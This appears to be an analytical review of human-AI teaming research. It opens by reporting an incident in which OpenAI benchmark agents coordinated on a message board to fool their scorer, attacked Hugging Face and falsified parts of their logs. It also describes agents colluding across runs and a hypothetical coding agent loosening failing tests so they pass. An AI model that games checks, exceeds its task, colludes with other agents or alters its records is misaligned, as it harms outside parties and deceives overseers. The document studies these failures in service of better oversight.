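Earlier the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two of the three investigators work for METR, and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

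OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness. Each agent's domain was its own task and target, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents fully isolated. However, they all installed software through the same internal service, which was not designed to keep its users apart. Some agents noticed through this service that others were at work. Most of the agents that went looking had tasks that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally made impossible to complete as set.

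Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one of them had set up. They worked mainly on ways to fool the program that scored their results. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of that work. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

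AISI staff had knowingly opened the internet connection and misjudged how agents would use it. OpenAI, by contrast, had planned to isolate its agents, but the shared service undermined that isolation. A diagram of the OpenAI test would have shown thousands of separate agents, and someone would have had to try passing a message between them to discover that it was wrong.

Stating the task more clearly cannot fully solve the problem either. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway. Klein and colleagues had asked that a machine signal when it cannot continue. An agent could have met that requirement by reporting that its task was impossible and stopping.

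In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. A supervisor reading an agent's log therefore cannot assume, as an operator reading a tank gauge normally can, that the system being monitored has not altered the record. An organisation that wants to check a digital boundary needs at least one record that the agent cannot write to.

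The account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

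Neither these figures nor AISI's give a rate for ordinary use. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents on the message board, but a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched. Many had impossible tasks, and some ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The two incidents do show that agents can leave an assigned domain through an opening that their supervisors allowed or overlooked. Ordinary office agents may have similar openings, since many also have internet access and share services with other programs.

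### Who is on the team

Everyone in the three-member drone crews knew who belonged to the crew, and the mission gave them no way to add a fourth member. Classical definitions and methods depend on a known list of members, so the question of how a team knows who its members are rarely comes up. O'Neill's definition requires the team to recognise each member's role, and a designer filling in an interdependence table starts with a column for each member.

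The ExploitGym agents formed something very like a team, though nobody had organized them into one. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents developed signals for holding, vetoing and stopping work. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the rest, and together the agents reached results that none could have reached alone.

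Much of this would satisfy the 2004 account of joint activity. The agents relaxed their own short-term goals for a shared one, directed each other and built up common ground. By those standards they were decent team players, but their team did not include the people responsible for them. The classical requirements describe how partners should work together but do not specify whose purposes the partnership should serve. That omission did little harm while people chose all the members of the team.

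At AISI, agents cooperated across runs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and material it was leaving behind. Later agents found and used them. This also affects measurement, because pass^k assumes that repeated attempts are independent. If the third attempt can read notes left by the second, counting both as successes partly counts the same success twice.

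An evaluation can also draw in people outside it. The maintainer who refused the harmful code did not know about the evaluation and had not agreed to take part, but supplied the check that AISI's own arrangements lacked. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Human teams have never had fixed membership. Hospital shifts change, and a fire brigade from the next town may arrive halfway through an emergency. But newcomers usually come through some form of admission, such as a rota, a uniform or an introduction, and the others can see that they have arrived. When a second agent begins to influence the first, the supervisor's screen may show no change.

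This can happen in everyday work without any misconduct. Suppose the developer's agent is repairing the invoice test while a colleague's agent works in the same code. The colleague's agent leaves the comment "Unreliable, safe to skip" beside the test, and the developer's agent reads it and skips the test. As far as the developer knows, nobody else was involved, so she would look for the cause in her own request or in the latest model update. She could trace the skipped test to the comment only if the code's history recorded which agent wrote the comment and on whose behalf. The organisation would have to arrange that before the agents started work.

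## Three proposals for revising the frameworks

The 2004 standards for a good team player need some revision if a group of agents can meet them while attacking a company's servers. Researchers disagree about how much. Three recent proposals keep the idea of a team of people and machines but differ over what has to change. An older, opposing view rejects that idea and holds that designers should build software as a tool.

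### Seven continuities and four differences

The mildest of the three proposals is that most of the older research carries over. Feigh (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming with Generative AI*, lists seven things that have stayed largely the same:

- the team's working environment and the machine's role in it
- people's need to understand what the machine is doing and why
- the measures of success, such as performance, workload, trust and situation awareness
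- the make-up of teams, usually one person and one agent
- the parts people play in experiments, including stand-ins who work for the experimenter
- the use of simulated tasks, with physical ones where necessary
- the ways in which automation can adapt, and the events that trigger a change

She then names four differences:

- *Who adapts.* An agent can take its teammates' strengths, weaknesses and preferences into account far more than earlier frameworks considered.
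- *The range of tasks.* It is broader, and behaviour that nobody planned is more likely.
- *Measures.* Researchers need new ones for how well an agent communicates, and information theory might supply some.
- *Expectations.* People now rely on the machine to behave ethically, to consider what they want, and even to care about not failing a teammate.

Feigh concludes that the area deserves its own name but should keep the proven methods. Her four differences don't include variation between runs or replacement of the model. Unplanned behaviour comes closest, but an agent can surprise people in the same way every time. She wrote the list quickly in January 2025 to start a conversation and expected to have missed something, so the omission isn't evidence that these things don't matter.

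A bigger problem with the list of continuities is that most of its items describe how researchers run their studies, and Feigh qualifies some of them with "at this point". If researchers put an LLM agent in a short simulation with one person and record the average score, they will probably find it much like the older machines. Such a study can't reveal a failure that appears on the eighth attempt or after an update. Some of the continuity may therefore come from how the experiments are designed.

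Her point about expectations still holds. The UK AI Security Institute was relying on the kind of good conduct she describes when it gave its agents internet access. But she lists what people expect of these systems and doesn't claim that the systems meet those expectations.

### Uncertainty about the path, the output and the agent

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, see a deeper break. They distinguish three uncertainties about an agent:

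- *Trajectory uncertainty* is about the course of action within one job. The agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, so nobody can know the whole path until the job is over.
- *Epistemic uncertainty* is about how well grounded an output is. A fluent explanation may have little evidence behind it, and with something like a plan, people can also disagree about what would make it good.
- *Regime uncertainty* is about what governs the agent from one job to the next. A supplier may change the model or its safety policies, a developer may add a tool, and stored memories may alter what the agent gives priority to.

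These kinds of uncertainty cover both gaps in Feigh's list, and they can occur separately. An agent that runs on a fixed model and only drafts letters has little trajectory or regime uncertainty, but someone still has to check whether what the letters say is true.

Lou and colleagues keep the three levels of team situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) but change what they apply to. With an older machine, a person mostly had to notice a recommendation, understand it and foresee the next step. With an agent, the person has to notice when a run takes a new direction, understand how the agent has divided up the task, and foresee where the plan is heading and what the agent will sacrifice to get there. Lou and colleagues also want researchers to assess the agent as well, including how it represents the person's intentions, because most studies have measured only the people.

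At the third level they introduce *projection congruence*, the degree to which a person and an AI system anticipate similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals over time. Two partners can agree on every fact about the present and still lack it. For example, if a deadline conflicts with a safety check, one may expect the team to skip the check while the other expects the team to miss the deadline.

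The theory of team situation awareness assumes that such gaps shrink with practice, as partners compare what they expected with what happened and correct their mental models. Lou and colleagues argue that with an open-ended agent this process can widen the gaps.

### One day with the billing program

For example, suppose the developer asks her agent on Monday morning to update the shop's billing program for new tax rules that take effect on Friday.

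1. *Ten past nine.* The agent decides to round the tax on each item, as the old code did. The new rules require rounding only the total. The agent mentions its choice once, deep in a long progress note.
2. *Noon.* The developer reads that 180 of 200 tests pass and replies, "Good, now fix the rest." She takes the other 20 for unfinished work. The agent's record now contains what looks like her approval of its approach.
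3. *Afternoon.* The agent builds refunds and discounts on top of the item-by-item rounding. The last 20 tests are still a penny out, so it changes them to accept a penny's difference.
4. *Five o'clock.* All 200 tests pass. The developer is more confident than she was at noon, and the program will charge some customers the wrong amount.

Each check-in gave the developer and the agent more to agree about, while the program moved further from what she wanted. Lou and colleagues would first point to the early choice, which limited everything built on it. They would also point to asynchronous updating, because the agent took dozens of steps between check-ins and its version of the task had changed while hers had not. The feedback was also circular, which they call feedback endogeneity, because the agent's report had shaped the reply that then guided it.

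Corrections can also go out of date, a problem called *corrective obsolescence*. Suppose the developer discovers the altered tests and tells the agent never to loosen a test again. The next day, the supplier replaces the model. The new model finds another one-penny discrepancy and deletes the test instead of loosening it, which her instruction, read literally, allows.

For projection congruence, Lou and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of anticipated outcomes instead of single predictions, though they give no formula. In this case an experimenter could ask the developer at noon what the agent will do about the 20 failing tests, then restart the agent 100 times from its noon state.

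| Next action | Developer's forecast | Share of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the rounding | 80% | 35% |
| Asks which rounding rule applies | 15% | 10% |
| Loosens the tests | 5% | 55% |

One simple measure is the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller figures in each row. Here it is 35 + 10 + 5, or 50 percent. The reruns show what the agent does. Lou and colleagues also want to know what it anticipates internally, but they admit this is hard to observe. The agent's behaviour is probably more useful to a developer planning her afternoon.

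Overlap captures only half of the definition. If the developer had known that the agent loosens tests in 55 percent of runs, her forecast would have been perfect, but the two would still have disagreed about what matters, because she would rather miss Friday's deadline than overcharge a customer. She could have planned around the agent by checking the tests herself, so predicting a partner is valuable even without shared priorities.

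### How far the argument reaches

The billing case shows that updating can widen a gap, not that it usually will. Both of the developer's check-ins covered test results. If the noon report had opened with the decisions that later work would depend on, she would probably have spotted the rounding within a minute. A human contractor who reported only test counts could have misled her in the same way, but he would have built less on the mistake by five o'clock.

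Teams can fail to converge even when the agent isn't open-ended. The drone crews with the rule-based pilot did worse on their last mission than on their first, although the pilot's rules didn't change. The classical expectation that practice brings partners together was already doubtful for a machine that couldn't learn from its partners.

Lou and colleagues offer a conceptual commentary and report no experiment of their own. The evidence they cite for anchoring, where an early suggestion continues to influence a person's later judgement, comes from research on people who receive advice from algorithms. They also limit their analysis to one person and one agent, so it doesn't cover the agents that left notes for each other in the 2026 tests. They name teams with several agents as a subject for future work.

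Their practical advice is to replace one-time delegation with *staged control*, in which a person has to renew the agent's authority at set points, such as before the agent extends its plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly, or passes part of the work to an outside system. These are sensible checkpoints, but the rounding choice would not have triggered any of them, since it was within the task, easy to reverse, and made entirely by the agent. It became hard to reverse only because other code came to depend on it.

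The developer could have stopped the agent at any time on Monday, but she saw no reason to. Lou and colleagues call this *oversight decoupling*, where a supervisor knows the state of the task and has the authority to intervene but can't see how the agent is making its decisions. They also ask for displays of the agent's intermediate goals, its trade-offs and whatever made it change its plan. In the billing case, those displays would have helped more than the checkpoints.

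### Twenty-four guidelines

Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, turn from theory to instructions for organisations. They worked in three phases:

1. They showed 15 experts in human-AI teaming a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. The experts then tried to turn existing design guidelines into requirements for a similar agent that would be better at teamwork.
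2. They searched a large database of computing research, found 241 papers and kept 93 empirical ones on people and LLMs working together. From these they drew 481 recommendations, many of them overlapping. Combined with the workshop's ideas, these became 27 guidelines.
3. They asked ten further experts how the guidelines might have prevented a failure by a coding, legal, travel or health assistant. Five answered a survey and five thought aloud. After merging guidelines that overlapped, the researchers had 24.

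Each guideline is a short rule for the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer or the organisation, with strategies for following the rule. Some guidelines apply at one stage of the work, such as setting up the team, and others apply throughout.

Yurrita and colleagues, unlike Feigh, provide for change, with a guideline to "accommodate evolving human knowledge and system updates". But they assume the underlying model is finished before teaming begins, and they leave its development out of scope. An organisation can reconcile the guideline with this assumption by treating a new model as a new team member and returning to the early guidelines, one of which says that teammates should tell each other what they can and can't do. This works only if the supplier announces the change.

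Another guideline is to "course-correct LLM agents that stray from team goals". A developer can write guidelines into the agent's instructions, or a supplier can train the model to follow them. Yurrita and colleagues assume that the model can comply, which is a large assumption because earlier experiments found that models often overlook written requirements. They acknowledge that LLM agents are hard to control and also suggest external means, including guards, sanctions, rewards and separate agents that watch for broken rules. Guards seem the most promising, because a program can block an action without relying on the agent to comply. It is less clear how a sanction would affect an agent that starts each job with no record of the last one.

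Using Operator as the example may have influenced the workshop. One expert said that an agent definitely shouldn't be able to modify the user's files. That rule is reasonable for a program that orders groceries, but it would prevent a coding agent from repairing anything.

The last group of experts improved the guidelines. For instance, they warned that explanations can make people rely on an agent too much, so the researchers changed "Provide explanations for output verification" to "Provide information for output verification". Their ratings also showed that the guidelines fitted the coding and legal cases well but the travel case less well. One expert asked of the travel case, "Who is the team here?" The experts saw a traveller's request as a single exchange, while the guidelines describe continuing work together.

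All of this is evidence that the guidelines are relevant and clear, but not that they work, since no team has used them in these studies. The researchers analysed only nine of the ten final responses because the quality of one had dropped, and all 25 experts were academics. One participant thought a database of past failures would be very useful but added that people "tend to write really bad documentation".

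### A tool instead of a teammate

Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor that all three proposals share, so he does not want to revise the frameworks. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers as partners and Douglas Engelbart wanted them to extend what people could do themselves.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) replaces the ten-level scale with two separate dimensions, the amount of automation and the amount of human control. On the old scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman thinks designers can often achieve high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. He would give the computer full control only for well-understood tasks, or where there is no time for a person to act, as with an airbag. Complex,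 poorly understood tasks need both high automation and high human control.

He writes that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and rejects Johnson and colleagues' work on coactive design by name. His alternatives include audit trails, reviews of near misses and independent oversight by regulators, auditors or insurers. He also favors interlocks, which are devices that make a dangerous action impossible. On some aircraft, for example, a pilot can reverse the engines' thrust only after a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground.

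These remedies suit LLM agents well because most don't require listing everything the agent might do. An organisation can keep a log the agent can't alter, or cut off the agent's access to the payment system, without foreseeing how a job will go. Shneiderman also saw that software can fail because the world around it changes. Google's system for predicting flu outbreaks worked at first, but the company withdrew it after its programmers failed to anticipate changes in search algorithms and in how people searched.

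The tool view is weaker at explaining how a person would steer an open-ended agent. Elevators and cameras have known functions, so a designer can provide a control for each function. A coding agent's work belongs among the poorly understood tasks, for which Shneiderman asks for high automation and high control, but in 2020 he placed such designs at the frontier of research. A user who wants full control over the agent has to approve every command, and many experienced users turn those approvals off.

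Teaming researchers and the National Academies committee reply that teammates need not have equal authority. The committee adds that three decades of teamwork research can make AI systems more centred on people. A speaker at a National Academies event in 2023 accepted that an AI teammate will and should behave differently from a human one, but said this "doesn't automatically make it a tool".

The reply succeeds against the objection that a machine teammate must have authority, since Johnson's team gave its robot's operator the sort of controls that Shneiderman wants. The two sides still disagree about initiative. Teaming researchers want a machine to volunteer information, negotiate over goals and adapt to its partners. As evidence that silence does harm, they have the synthetic pilot, which slowed its crews down by failing to offer information in time. Shneiderman thinks that presenting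 the machine as a partner obscures who is responsible for the result.

In a discussion on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human-AI-Robot Teaming Technical Group* forum, critics raise a different objection, that machines lack the mental models and self-awareness a teammate needs. More capable models may weaken that objection but not Shneiderman's, because people can still be unclear about their responsibility for a very capable machine.

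Some recent evidence supports his worry about the label. According to the business magazine Success, a study led by Emma Wiles of Boston University found that managers checked identical work less carefully when they believed it came from an AI "employee" instead of an AI tool. In Wiles's survey of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 31 percent said they already presented AI as a teammate. An "employee" is not quite a teammate, though, and in *Working With AI*, an online study with 217 participants, introducing an AI system as a tool or as a teammate did not change how people saw it. The team's cohesion was related to participants' own view of the system's role.

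These studies concern what people call the machine, which an organisation could settle by choosing another word. They can't show whether an agent that takes the initiative is better or worse to work with. *What's in a Name? (2026)* argues, fairly, that use of the word "teammate" has spread faster than evidence about its effects, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like? (2025)*, a collection of essays, shows that specialists are still debating the question.

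### Where the views conflict

The three proposals have some common ground in practice, and an organisation could adopt them all at once. Lou and colleagues want a person to renew the agent's authority, Yurrita and colleagues want someone to correct an agent that strays, and Shneiderman wants logs and interlocks.

The advice on feedback conflicts. Yurrita and colleagues want people and agents to learn from their past interactions. Lou and colleagues warn that such learning can entrench a shared mistake, because the agent's earlier output has influenced the person's response. Something similar happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and the model became more flattering. Feedback on whether a result was correct is safer than feedback on whether someone liked it, but it often arrives much later.

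The proposals also conflict over measurement. Feigh considers the established measures largely sound but would add measures of communication. If Lou and colleagues are right, a developer at five o'clock on Monday could score well on situation awareness because she knows the state of every software test, and still have lost control of the program.

An experiment could test the three proposals and the tool view against each other. Developers might work with an agent for eight weeks, and the experimenters would replace its model at the end of week four. Some developers would see only results at each check-in, while others would also see the agent's main decisions. Some teams would follow the 24 guidelines. Some teams would have an agent that volunteers warnings and suggestions, while others would have a version of the same agent with strict limits, full logs and no initiative. The researchers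 haven't made predictions this specific, but their arguments suggest the following.

| View | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feigh | The usual measures of trust, workload and awareness identify the teams that go on to do well | Teams with equal scores in week four do very differently in week five |
| Lou and colleagues | Developers who see only results grow more confident but no better at forecasting the agent's actions | Their forecasts improve with practice as much as everyone else's |
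| Yurrita and colleagues | Teams that follow the guidelines make fewer mistakes and recover sooner from the new model | They do no better than teams without guidelines |
| Shneiderman | Developers catch more mistakes with the limited, fully logged agent | They catch more with the agent that takes the initiative |

More than one of these expectations could be right. The experimenters would have to use the same term for the agent in every group, or they couldn't tell whether developers checked its work less because of how it behaved or because someone had called it a teammate.
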